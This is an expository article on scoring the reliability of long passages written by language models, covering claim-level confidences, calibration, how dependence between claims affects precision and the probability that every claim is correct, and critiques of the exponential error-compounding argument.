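# Dependent claims and the reliability of whole passages written by language models

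## Claims, confidences and the question asked of a passage

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing probabilities for each next token from all the text before it. People use these models to write biographies, legal summaries, medical explanations and other long answers, which often mix true statements with false ones. Researchers call the false statements hallucinations, and they read as fluently as the rest. Uncertainty quantification attaches numbers to a model's output to help readers judge how far to trust it. Most of its methods were developed for short answers that make a single claim, for which one number is enough. A long answer makes dozens of claims, and whether one is correct is often related to whether those around it are.

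A *passage* is a model's whole answer (papers also call it a response, generation or document). A *claim* is a short statement, extracted from the passage, that someone can judge true or false. A *claim confidence* is a number from 0 to 1 meant to indicate how likely the claim is to be true. A *passage score* is a single number for the whole passage, usually computed from the claim confidences.

The claim became the usual unit of evaluation because a sentence can mix supported and unsupported claims, in which case neither "true" nor "false" fits the whole sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) asked three commercial systems of the time for biographies of 183 people. The average answer contained between 26 and 41 claims, depending on the system. ChatGPT averaged 4.4 claims per sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

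### From a passage to a score

Suppose a user asks for a biography of Ilse Maren, an invented chemist, and the model writes: "Ilse Maren was an Austrian chemist who grew up in Linz. She took her doctorate in Vienna, where she met the physicist Paul Orth. In 1938 she received the Arlt Medal." Another system, usually a second language model, then splits the text into claims. Let $n$ be the number of claims, here eight. For claim $i$, let $Y_i$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let $p_i$ be its confidence.

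| $i$ | Claim | $Y_i$ | $p_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maren was a chemist | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Maren was Austrian | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Maren grew up in Linz | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Maren took her doctorate in Vienna | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | Maren met Paul Orth in Vienna | 0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | Paul Orth was a physicist | 1 | 0.8 |
| 7 | Maren received the Arlt Medal | 1 | 0.6 |
| 8 | Maren received the Arlt Medal in 1938 | 0 | 0.2 |

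The labels $Y_i$ come from checking each claim against a source. Min and colleagues paid annotators to check claims against Wikipedia, and called claims "supported" rather than true because sources can disagree. Labels exist only for evaluation. When an ordinary user asks about Maren, nobody has checked the claims, and only the $p_i$ are available.

The labelling rests on three assumptions: whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, every claim carries equal weight, and the items in the source neither conflict nor overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the procedure, keeps all three. Equal weight is a strong assumption, because it means Orth's profession counts for as much as Maren's.

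Claim 6 also raises a problem that the annotators faced. If Maren never met Orth, his profession has no place in her biography, even if he was a physicist. The annotators labelled such claims "irrelevant". They gave this label to 14% of the claims of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and to 8% of ChatGPT's, usually because the claim depended on an earlier unsupported one. Irrelevant claims count against the model in the published scores. Dependence between claims therefore affects the labels, before anyone has computed a confidence.

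The confidences have three main sources. The first is agreement across resampled answers. The same model answers the same prompt several more times, and the confidence is the share of those answers that support the claim. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, drew ten further answers per prompt and used a separate program to estimate whether each one entailed the claim. On a simple count, the 0.8 for claim 4 would mean that eight of ten further biographies put the doctorate in Vienna. The second source is token probabilities. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, matched each claim to the words that express it and took the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for those tokens. The third source is the model's stated confidence, such as a rating from 0 to 10 that it gives on request.

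None of these numbers measures truth directly. A false claim can have high agreement if it is a common misconception, which will recur across resampled answers, while an invented date tends to change each time. *DECK* (2026), a classification of hallucinations, therefore treats agreement and token probability as separate signals. It predicts that a single biography will contain errors of both kinds, but its experiments cover only short answers with one claim each.

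The last step combines the eight confidences. Their average is 0.65, the smallest is 0.2, and their product is about 0.01. All three have served as passage scores. The better choice between 0.65 and 0.01 for the Maren biography depends on what the reader wanted to know and on what the individual confidences mean.

### What a confidence means

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. When confidence is calibrated, about 90% of the claims that receive 0.9 are true. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, not of any single claim. The common measure is expected calibration error. It sorts claims into bands by confidence (Liu and colleagues used ten), takes the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of claims. If a band contains 200 claims with an average confidence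 of 0.75, and 120 of them are true, its gap is 0.15.

Claim confidences are so far only roughly calibrated. Bouchard and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025, and most of their scoring methods rarely brought the calibration error below 0.1. Good calibration is also not enough to make confidences useful. If 60% of the claims in a collection are true, a method that gave every claim a confidence of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help the reader decide which claims to doubt.

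A calibrated confidence applies to a claim by itself, so it can leave out how the claim's probability depends on whether other claims are true. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies, each with a claim about where the subject studied and then a claim about someone the subject met there. The first claim is true in 60 biographies, and the second is also true in 45 of those. In the other 40, the second claim is true in only 10. The *marginal probability* of the second claim, averaged over whether the first is true, is therefore 55%. Its *conditional probability* is 75% (45 of 60) if the first claim is true and 25% (10 of 40) if it is false. A method that always assigned the second claim a confidence of 55% would be calibrated but would not reflect this difference.

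The probability that both claims are true is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. The same multiplication extends to any number of claims under the name of the chain rule:

$$P(\text{all true}) = P(Y_1=1)\times P(Y_2=1\mid Y_1=1)\times\dots\times P(Y_n=1\mid Y_1=\dots=Y_{n-1}=1)$$

Each factor after the first is the probability of a claim given that all the earlier claims are true. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a method for scoring the conclusions of language-model agents, relies on this rule. Its most important point for passage scores is that marginal probabilities generally do not determine the probability that all the claims hold. The Maren table has marginal confidences at best, and refining its individual entries would not show how the claims depend on one another.

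A claim's probability can also be conditional on the preceding text having been written, rather than on that text being true. Token probabilities are conditional in this sense because they depend on the exact words the model has already written in the passage. Resampled answers each start again from the prompt and develop differently, so agreement among them averages over many possible earlier texts and is closer to a marginal probability. The two measures can therefore differ for the same claim without either being wrong.

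### Three questions about one passage

A reader may want to know what fraction of the claims is true. This is the *factual precision* of the passage, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i Y_i$, which is 5/8 for the Maren biography. It suits a developer comparing two versions of a model over thousands of biographies, where the overall share of true claims matters much more than any single error. It ignores omissions, so a model can raise its precision by writing less and making only claims that are likely to be true.

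A lawyer about to file a text instead needs to know whether every claim in it is true. The relevant quantity is the *all-correct probability*, $P(Y_1=\dots=Y_n=1)$. One invented precedent is enough to spoil the filing, and the Maren biography fails this test just as a passage with eight errors would. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), an evaluation of systems that retrieve legal documents before answering, therefore reports hallucination rates per answer as well as per claim.

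An editor who will check and repair the text is concerned with the number of errors, $\sum_i (1-Y_i)$, because each error takes time to find and correct. There are three in the example. For a single passage of known length, the number of errors and factual precision can each be computed from the other, but passages of different lengths can have the same precision and different numbers of errors. A precision of 90% means one error in a passage of ten claims and four in a passage of forty.

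A small test in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) shows that these questions differ in practice. Three tools answered queries about a set of documents, and ChatGPT and Gemini each hallucinated in 40% of their answers. The lawyer would rate the two equally. But Gemini's faulty answers contained four hallucinations on average and ChatGPT's 1.5, which is a large difference to the editor. The whole test had only 40 answers, 12 of them faulty, so the averages illustrate the distinction but are not enough to rank the tools.

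Developers' own figures diverge in the same way. In the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of incorrect claims fell from 12.7% for the older model o3 to 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, a little under threefold. The share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim fell from 22.0% to 4.8%, more than fourfold. The comparison is imperfect because the second measure counts only major errors. OpenAI's later announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.4*, shows a gap in the other direction. On prompts where users had flagged errors, the new model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. Longer answers would produce such a gap, and so would responses that lost some of their errors but kept at least one. The two percentages are not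 enough to decide between these explanations, because they don't show how the errors are distributed across responses.

Calibration also depends on the question asked of the passage. If a score of 0.9 stands for the all-correct probability, nine in ten passages with that score should be free of error. If it stands for factual precision, 90% of the claims in those passages should be right on average, though every passage may well contain an error. It is easier to calibrate a passage score for factual precision than to calibrate the confidences of individual claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compared the two levels for open models, using the average claim confidence as the passage score. For biographies by Llama3-8B-Instruct, with confidences from resampling, the calibration error was 10.0 percentage points for claims and 5.6 for passages. Averaging reduces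 the error because confidences that are too high can offset others that are too low. This doesn't help the lawyer, because a safe claim doesn't make up for a false one.

### Where the dependence comes from

A model draws token $y_t$ from the probabilities $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the *prefix*, the text the model has already written. The model therefore writes each claim conditional on all the claims before it, true or false. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that after one unlikely but plausible-sounding error, every later prediction starts from the altered text, and the passage can move away from the facts while staying fluent at each step.

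This *influence of earlier text* is one source of dependence. Once the Maren biography says "She took her doctorate in Vienna", the model is more likely to write that she met Orth there, although she could have studied in Graz and still met him in Vienna. Researchers call it *snowballing* when an earlier error makes later errors more likely. Earlier text can also help. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), on reducing hallucinations in industrial use, notes that one misread condition can undermine everything that depends on it and that one correct step can support many later ones, but it does not estimate the size of either effect.

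A *shared cause* affects many claims at once without any claim influencing another. If the training data contained almost nothing about Maren, then Linz, the doctorate and the medal are all guesses, whatever order the model wrote them in. The question can also be a shared cause. In the legal evaluation, questions built on an incorrect assumption frequently had some of the highest rates of faulty answers, because many systems answered as if the assumption were true.

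*Logical overlap* between claims does not depend on how the model works. Claim 8 cannot be true unless claim 7 is, whoever wrote the biography. The amount of overlap depends largely on the splitting step. A splitter that kept "Maren received the Arlt Medal in 1938" and dropped the shorter claim would leave seven claims, and factual precision would fall from 5/8 to 4/7, even though the passage was unchanged and still had three errors. Lists also inflate the count. "Katherine Ryan was a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer", an example from Bouchard and colleagues, is one sentence but yields five claims, so it counts five times in any average over claims.

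In a table of labels, the influence of earlier text and a shared cause can look the same, since both make false claims occur together. Min and colleagues found that precision was lower towards the end of a biography and offered one explanation of each kind. Errors may propagate from earlier claims to later ones, or biographies may open with nationality and profession, which are common in the training data, and end with details that are rare there. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tries to hold topic difficulty constant by examining only passages that contain both supported and unsupported claims. That removes the passages in which the model got everything wrong, but the sample still includes passages with one error and passages with one true claim, and their subjects are unlikely to be equally difficult. An intervention separates the causes better. An experimenter can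 replace "Vienna" with the correct city in the prefix, let the same model continue from there, and check whether the claim about Orth changes. The model's knowledge of Maren is unchanged, so any systematic change must come from the text.

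## What dependence does to the arithmetic

Dependence between claims doesn't change the expected factual precision of a passage. It strongly affects how far a single passage's precision strays from that expectation, and it can greatly change the probability that every claim is correct. A passage of 20 claims, each with a marginal probability of 0.9 of being correct, illustrates both effects.

### Expected precision and its spread

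The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms depend on one another. If each confidence $p_i$ is the correct marginal probability, then

$$E\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i Y_i\Big]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i.$$

The average of 0.65 for the Maren biography therefore does not depend on how her doctorate relates to her meeting with Orth. In the 20-claim passage, 18 claims are true on average, however the claims depend on one another.

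The spread around 18 does depend on the correlation. The variance of the number of true claims is the sum of the claims' own variances and of the covariances between them. Suppose every claim has the same probability $p$ and every pair has the same within-passage correlation $\rho$. Each claim contributes $p(1-p)$, and each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs contributes $\rho\,p(1-p)$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i Y_i\Big)=np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

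If the pairs have different correlations, the formula still holds with $\rho$ as their average. For the 20 claims, independence gives a variance of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 1.3 claims. With $\rho=0.2$, the bracket equals 4.8 and the standard deviation rises to 2.9 claims.

The bracket grows with $n$, so even a weak correlation matters in a long passage. At $\rho=0.05$, the variance is nearly twice its independent value for 20 claims and about six times that value for 100. Correlation also limits how much the standard deviation of factual precision falls as passages get longer. Under independence, it falls from 6.7 percentage points at 20 claims to 3.4 at 80. With $\rho=0.2$, it falls only from 14.7 to 13.7, and it stays above 13.4 at any length.

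Survey statisticians call the bracket the design effect. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) estimated it for language models in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They put ten separately drawn problems into each prompt, such as shifting every letter of a string or adding two long numbers, and compared the variation between replies with what independence predicts. The ratio of observed to predicted variation ranged from 1.0 to 5.9, depending on the model and the task. Setting $1+9\rho$ equal to those values gives correlations between 0 and about 0.54. The items were whole problems, not factual claims, so the figures don't carry over to biographies, but they show that answers within one reply can be strongly correlated even when the problems are drawn separately.

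Calibration error does not measure dependence between claims. Suppose each passage contains 20 claims, nine passages in ten are wholly true, the tenth is wholly false, and every claim receives a confidence of 0.9. Exactly 90% of the claims are true, so the calibration error is zero. But each passage has a precision of either 100% or 0%, and the number of true claims per passage has a standard deviation of 6. A test set of 100 such passages contains 2,000 labelled claims but only 100 independent outcomes, so error bars that treat all 2,000 claims as independent are far too narrow.

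### How far the all-correct probability can move

The claims cannot all be true more often than the least likely of them is true, which gives an upper limit. For the lower limit, the probability that at least one claim is false is no greater than the sum of the individual probabilities of being false, $\sum_i(1-p_i)$. Together,

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i p_i-(n-1)\Big)\ \le\ P(\text{all true})\ \le\ \min_i p_i.$$

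If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is the product of the $p_i$, which lies within that range. For the 20 claims, the product is $0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$, while the range runs from 0 to 0.9. The probability is 0.9 if every passage is either wholly true or wholly false. It is 0 if the model makes exactly two errors in every passage, in random places, although each claim is still true 90% of the time.

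The range narrows when the confidences are very high. With 20 claims at 0.99 each, the limits are 0.80 and 0.99, and the product is 0.82. The lower limit is one minus the expected number of errors, so it is useful only when a passage contains less than one error on average. The Maren confidences sum to 5.2, which implies 2.8 expected errors and a lower limit of 0. The upper limit is 0.2, the confidence in the claim that she received the medal in 1938. The product is 0.012, which is pessimistic partly because it counts the medal twice. The dated medal claim implies the undated one, so the product should include the 0.2 but not the 0.6. Dropping the 0.6 raises it to 0.021.

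Reliability engineers have the same problem with a series system, which works only if every component works. Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra (2025), in *Use of copula functions in error assessment*, examine the error that comes from treating dependent components as independent. They find that, for an arbitrary joint distribution, assuming independence can make the system's calculated survival probability either too high or too low.

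If each claim is at least as likely to be true when all the earlier ones are true as it is overall, then every factor in the chain rule is at least $p_i$, and the probability that the whole passage is correct is at least the product of the $p_i$. This condition usually holds when the claims draw on information about the same subject. Ten correct statements about Maren are evidence that the model has reliable information about her, which makes its next statement about her more likely to be correct.

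### A shared cause compared with a chain

The *beta-binomial* model puts numbers on a shared cause. For each passage it first draws an accuracy $\theta$, which stands for how well the model knows the subject, from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Each claim is then true with probability $\theta$, independently of the others. The correlation arises entirely from not knowing $\theta$. To obtain a mean of 0.9 and $\rho=0.2$, the two parameters of the beta distribution must be 3.6 and 0.4, and the all-correct probability is

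$$P(\text{all true})=\prod_{k=0}^{19}\frac{3.6+k}{4+k}\approx 0.46.$$

That is almost four times the product, even though the marginal probabilities are the same. Each factor is the probability that the next claim is true given that all the previous ones were, and the factors rise from 0.90 for the first claim to 0.92 for the second and 0.98 for the twentieth. They rise because an error-free beginning is evidence that the subject is well known, even though none of the claims influences any other. For 100 claims, the model gives a 0.25 probability that all are true, while independence gives about 0.00003.

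Snowballing needs a different model, such as a Markov chain, in which the probability of an error depends only on whether the previous claim was an error. Suppose an error is 1.7 times as likely after a false claim as after a true one, which is about the ratio researchers have measured. To keep the overall error rate at 10%, the rate must be 9.3% after a true claim and 15.9% after a false one. The probability that all 20 claims are correct is then $0.9\times 0.9065^{19}\approx 0.14$, close to the 0.12 expected if errors were independent.

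Part of the gap between 0.14 and 0.46 arises because neighbouring claims in this chain have a correlation of only 0.07. Raising it to 0.2, to match the beta-binomial model, gives error rates of 8% after a true claim and 28% after a false one, but the probability that all twenty claims are true is still only 0.18. This is because correlation in a chain fades quickly with distance, from 0.2 between neighbours to 0.04 at two steps and 0.008 at three, whereas ignorance of the subject affects the first claim and the twentieth equally. To reach 0.46, a chain would need errors to be about twenty times as likely after a false claim as after a true one.

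The chain may leave out some dependence, because a language model conditions on all the preceding text and not just on the last claim. If the first error multiplied the risk of error in every later claim by 1.7, and the average error rate stayed at 10%, the probability that every claim is correct would be about 0.21. This effect is larger than the chain's but much smaller than that of the shared cause.

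| How the errors fall | Standard deviation (claims) | All-correct probability | Average errors in a passage with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two in every passage | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Independently | 1.3 | 0.12 | 2.3 |
| Chain, next error 1.7 times as likely | 1.4 | 0.14 | 2.3 |
| Chain, neighbour correlation 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.18 | 2.5 |
| Beta-binomial, $\rho=0.2$ | 2.9 | 0.46 | 3.7 |
| Passages wholly true or wholly false | 6.0 | 0.90 | 20.0 |

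In every row, each claim has the same 0.9 probability of being correct, and passages average two errors. If more passages are entirely correct, the remaining passages must therefore contain more errors on average. Clustering helps the lawyer but makes the editor's workload less predictable. The chance of five or more errors in a passage is 4% under independence and 16% in the beta-binomial model.

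### What correlations between pairs leave open

The all-correct probability cannot be computed from $\rho$ and the mean of $\theta$ alone, because it also depends on the shape of the distribution of $\theta$. The beta-binomial figure of 0.46 is for a beta distribution, and other distributions with the same mean and the same $\rho$ can give different figures.

Suppose that the model makes no errors for 64% of subjects, and that for the other 36% each claim has a probability of 0.72 of being correct. Every claim then has a marginal probability of 0.9, every pair has a correlation of 0.2, and the all-correct probability is 0.64. Suppose instead that the model describes the wrong person in about 2% of passages and gets everything wrong, while in the rest each claim has a probability of 0.92 of being correct. The marginal probability and correlation are the same, but the all-correct probability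 is 0.18. Rare total failures and patchy knowledge of many subjects can therefore produce the same correlation, even though someone who needs an error-free text is much less likely to get one in the second example.

If each of 20 claims has a 0.9 probability of being correct and every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the probability that all 20 are correct can be anywhere from 0 to 0.68. It would be 0 if, for example, 89.6% of passages contained exactly one error, 4% contained ten and 6.4% contained eleven, all in random places. The average would still be two errors and $\rho$ would still be 0.2, but every passage would contain an error. This case is artificial, but it shows that positive correlation between pairs does not guarantee an all-correct probability above the product of the individual probabilities. If the correlation is unknown, the range is 0 to 0.9, so measuring it lowers only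 the upper limit.

The reason lies in a formula that Bhattacharjee and colleagues use for components, the inclusion-exclusion rule. For claims it reads

$$P(\text{all true})=1-S_1+S_2-S_3+\dots+(-1)^nS_n,$$

where $S_1$ adds up the probabilities that each claim is false, $S_2$ the probabilities that each pair is false together, $S_3$ the same for each triple, and so on. Marginals supply $S_1$ and pairwise correlations supply $S_2$. In the example, $S_1=2$ and $S_2=190\times 0.028=5.32$, and stopping there gives 4.32, which isn't even a probability. The higher terms are indispensable, and a table of correlations does not contain them. A joint model fills the gap by assuming a form for the dependence, as the beta-binomial does.

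### The argument from $p^n$

The product also appears in a well-known argument that long outputs are bound to fail. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) defined $e$ as the probability that a produced token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows, and he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". With $e=1\%$, the probability halves about every 70 tokens. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that his September 2025 slides added the condition "assuming independence of errors" to the formula.

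The argument does not require errors to be independent. LeCun's slide shows a tree of all token sequences with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Since a sequence can leave the smaller tree only while it is still inside, $1-e$ can be read as the probability that the next token is correct given that all earlier ones are. By the chain rule, the product of these conditional probabilities is exactly the probability that the whole sequence is correct, however the errors depend on each other. Exponential decay then requires only that $e$ stay roughly constant as the text grows.

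Whether $p^n$ gives the probability that all $n$ claims are correct depends on whether $p$ is the marginal probability that a claim is correct or its accuracy after an error-free prefix. In the beta-binomial example, the marginal is 0.90 at every position, but the accuracy after an error-free prefix rises from 0.90 to 0.98. Multiplying the twenty conditional accuracies gives the correct probability of an error-free passage, 0.46, whereas raising the marginal to the twentieth power gives 0.12.

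*Toward Epistemic Stability* applies the formula to lists of components and other outputs with many elements. With $p=0.9$ and $n=10$, it obtains a probability of 0.35 that the whole output is correct. The paper offers the formula as an aid to intuition because real errors are not independent, and it argues that cascades of errors can lower the true probability while correct early steps can raise it. However, it defines $p$ as the probability that a single prediction is correct, which is a marginal probability. When $p$ is defined this way, cascades ordinarily raise the probability that a whole passage is correct, because errors that cluster in some passages leave more passages without any.

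The claim about cascades sounds right because people often have the other $p$, marginal accuracy, in mind. Suppose each of the ten elements has an accuracy of 0.9 as long as no error has occurred, and everything after the first error is false. The all-correct probability is still $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$, the same as if errors had no consequences, because the cascade starts only after the passage has failed the lawyer's test. But the cascade reduces the average number of true elements across all passages from nine to 5.9, so marginal accuracy falls to 59%. Raising that figure to the tenth power gives an all-correct probability of 0.005, about seventy times too low.

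Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, states the valid version of the argument for claims. If the risk of an error in the next claim is at least $\alpha$ after every error-free history, then the probability that the first $M$ claims are all true is at most $(1-\alpha)^M$. The proof requires this lower bound on the risk but not independence, and Pakniyat leaves measuring $\alpha$ to later work. The lower-bound assumption fails in the beta-binomial model, where the risk after $k$ true claims is $0.4/(4+k)$ and falls towards zero as the error-free history grows, so the probability that 100 claims are all correct could still be 0.25.

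Long answers can also be less reliable than independent errors at a constant rate would predict. Hou and colleagues measured how often models gave a completely correct answer as the task grew longer, on problems with a single right solution. Accuracy stayed almost perfect for short problems and then collapsed around a length that ranged from 7 to 344 steps. The decay was faster than exponential on all 19 combinations of model and task. They take this as evidence that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, but leave the mechanism open. Their curves rule out independent errors at a constant rate, but a per-step error rate that rises with the length of the task would produce the same shape without any link between steps. If each step's overall error rate stayed constant, positive dependence would slow the decay, so something in these tasks must have made errors more frequent.

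Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue for slower decay on different grounds. Most tokens, in their view, follow almost automatically from syntax and context, and only a few key tokens carry a serious risk. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, they write

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. If $k$ grows more slowly than $n$, or stops growing, reliability falls far more gently than $(1-e)^n$. They describe the model as a synthesis of other work and have not fitted it to data.

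Their point about unequal tokens is sound, and it is a good reason to count claims instead of tokens. At a 1% risk of error for every token, a text of 1,000 tokens is correct with probability 0.00004. If only 90 tokens carry that risk, the probability is 0.40. Their claim that $k$ grows slowly is harder to accept for factual writing. Their main evidence is that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context, but if that share stays constant, the probability that a text is correct still decays exponentially with length, only at a lower rate. They also list factual claims among the key tokens. A biography with twice as many claims has roughly twice as many opportunities for error, unless the later claims are easier, and Min and colleagues found that precision fell towards the end of biographies.

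Another objection is that models can correct themselves. A comment on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that a model reasoning in writing may reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) proposes testing the exponential formula against a chain with two states, on track and off track, and some probability of recovery at each step. If the chain has a 1% chance of leaving the track and a 20% chance of returning at each step, it is on track about 95% of the time in the long run, although the probability that it has never left the track after 200 steps is 13%.

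The first figure matters for a calculation where only the final answer counts. The second is closer to what the lawyer needs, since a false claim on page two remains in the filing even if page three is accurate. Returning to accurate claims after an error helps a passage only if the model also removes the error, or makes the correction in a draft the reader never sees.

Error correction can also lower $e$ itself. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models play the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, for more than a million moves without a mistake. Each move was a separate request containing only the information needed for that step, and the system kept sampling until one move was $k$ votes ahead of every other. In the simplified case of one correct and one wrong candidate, where each vote is correct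 with probability $p$, the correct candidate wins with probability $1/(1+((1-p)/p)^k)$. At $p=0.99$ and $k=4$, the probability of getting a million moves right is about 0.99. Without voting, it would be $0.99^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which is effectively zero. The exponential law still applies, but with a far smaller error rate per step. The method works only if the correct candidate is the most likely one. If the model's most frequent answer about Maren's doctorate is Vienna and the truth is Graz, more votes make Vienna more likely to win.

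### Believing each claim and believing all of them

Philosophers call the gap between the single claim and the whole text the preface paradox, after Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965). An author has checked every statement in a new book and believes each one. But readers have corrected the author's earlier work, so the author also believes, and admits in the preface, that the new book contains a mistake somewhere. Both beliefs seem reasonable, yet the statements in the book and the admission in the preface cannot all be true. *Beliefs and Probabilities* (2023), a law-review article, finds the same conflict whenever a scholar thanks colleagues and adds that the remaining errors are the author's own.

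An author can consistently have 0.9 confidence in each of 20 statements and 0.12 confidence that all of them are true. The conflict arises when belief is treated as yes-or-no, with anything above, say, 0.8 counting as believed. If the statements are independent, the author believes each one and also believes, at 0.88, that at least one is false. If the book is wholly right or wholly wrong, the author should believe all 20 together at 0.9, and the preface's admission of error is unjustified. In the beta-binomial case, the probability that all 20 are true is 0.46, so the author should believe neither that the book is free of error nor that it contains an error.

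Marking each claim in a generated passage as "reliable" above some threshold recreates the paradox, because readers will tend to take 20 such marks as approval of the whole text. The lower limit guarantees a 0.9 probability that all 20 claims are correct, however they depend on each other, only if the average confidence per claim is at least 0.995. Few confidence estimates are accurate enough at that level to support the guarantee.

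Makinson's author can draw on the record of earlier books, which is evidence that confidences in individual claims don't provide. A developer can likewise count what share of a model's past passages contained no error. This share reflects every order of dependence among the claims, and the developer needs no formula to account for it. But it is a single figure for all passages of that kind, so it is the same for a biography of an obscure chemist as for one of a famous chemist.

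## Shared causes: why claims in one passage stand or fall together

A model has probably learned far more about a famous chemist than about an obscure one. Such differences are one shared cause of dependence between claims, and the way a system splits and checks the text adds others.

### How well the model knows the subject

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, sorted 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models into three tiers by visits to their Wikipedia pages. They asked three language models to write about each subject and had an automatic checker compare 25 to 30 claims per subject with Wikipedia. GPT-5's factual precision was between 0.74 and 0.88 for the best-known tier and between 0.50 and 0.63 for the least-known. Most subjects belong to the least-known tier. Among rivers, for example, 81 of the roughly 40,900 with an English Wikipedia page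 drew a third of all visits to river pages. The real gap may be wider, because the sample left out subjects whose pages were too short to check claims against.

Let $\theta$ again be the accuracy of a passage, and let $p$ be its average over passages. If the claims are independent once $\theta$ is fixed, the within-passage correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{p(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a model gets 80% of claims right for half of its subjects and 55% for the other half, roughly the gap for GPT-5. Then $p$ is 0.675, the variance of $\theta$ is 0.0156, and $\rho$ is 0.07.

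Fame is only a rough guide to what a model knows, so the full variation between passages should be larger. Chakrabarti fitted a regression in which every passage has its own baseline on the log-odds scale, $\log(\theta/(1-\theta))$. For Qwen3-32B, an open model, the baselines had a standard deviation of 1.20 on general-knowledge prompts and 2.17 on biographies. With a standard deviation of 1.20, if a typical passage has an accuracy of 80%, a passage one standard deviation better has 93% and one standard deviation worse has 55%. Combined with the average share of true claims (75% for the general prompts, 65% for the biographies), the two standard deviations imply a $\rho$ of about 0.19 for general prompts and 0.41 for biographies. The calculation assumes normally distributed baselines and ignores the decline in accuracy towards the end of a passage. The biographies covered only 64 people,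 so 0.41 is a rough figure.

Neighbouring claims seem to be more closely related than claims in general. If errors are equally common at both positions, the correlation between neighbours is the error rate after a false claim minus the error rate after a true one. For Qwen3-8B, Chakrabarti reports rates of 65% and 23%, which give a correlation of 0.42. The passage baselines for the same model imply a $\rho$ of only about 0.21. Ignorance of the subject affects all pairs alike, so the extra correlation between neighbours must have another source, such as the influence of earlier text or overlap between claims from one sentence.

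### Computing the correlation from labels

No published evaluation of long answers appears to report $\rho$ for the claims in a passage. Anyone with the claim labels grouped by passage can compute it, as in this invented example of six passages with ten claims each.

| Passage | True claims | Share true | Squared distance from 0.8 | Share true × share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
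| B | 10 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| C | 9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| D | 8 | 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| E | 6 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| F | 5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Total | 48 | | 0.22 | 0.74 |

The overall share of true claims is 48/60, or 0.8. One-way analysis of variance compares the variation between passages, $B$, with the variation within them, $W$. To get $B$, multiply 0.22 by the ten claims per passage and divide by the number of passages minus one: $10\times 0.22/5=0.44$. To get $W$, multiply 0.74 by ten and divide by the number of claims minus the number of passages: $10\times 0.74/54=0.137$. Then

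$$\rho=\frac{B-W}{B+(n-1)W}=\frac{0.44-0.137}{0.44+9\times 0.137}\approx 0.18.$$

If the claims were independent, $B$ and $W$ would be equal on average and $\rho$ would be close to zero. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate for exam questions grouped by school subject. Six passages are far too few in practice, because the standard 95% interval for $\rho$ in this example runs from about 0.01 to 0.65. When passages contain different numbers of claims, an adjusted average of those numbers replaces the ten claims per passage used here.

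### One fact counted many times

Splitting a passage into claims also creates correlation between them. *Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about Michael Collins that yields four claims: that he was the command module pilot of Apollo 11 in 1969, that he was the command module pilot of Apollo 11, that he was a command module pilot, and that he was a pilot. If the first claim is true, the other three must be true as well, so one fact contributes four true labels. A wrong year would make only the first claim false, but if Collins had never been a pilot, all four would be false.

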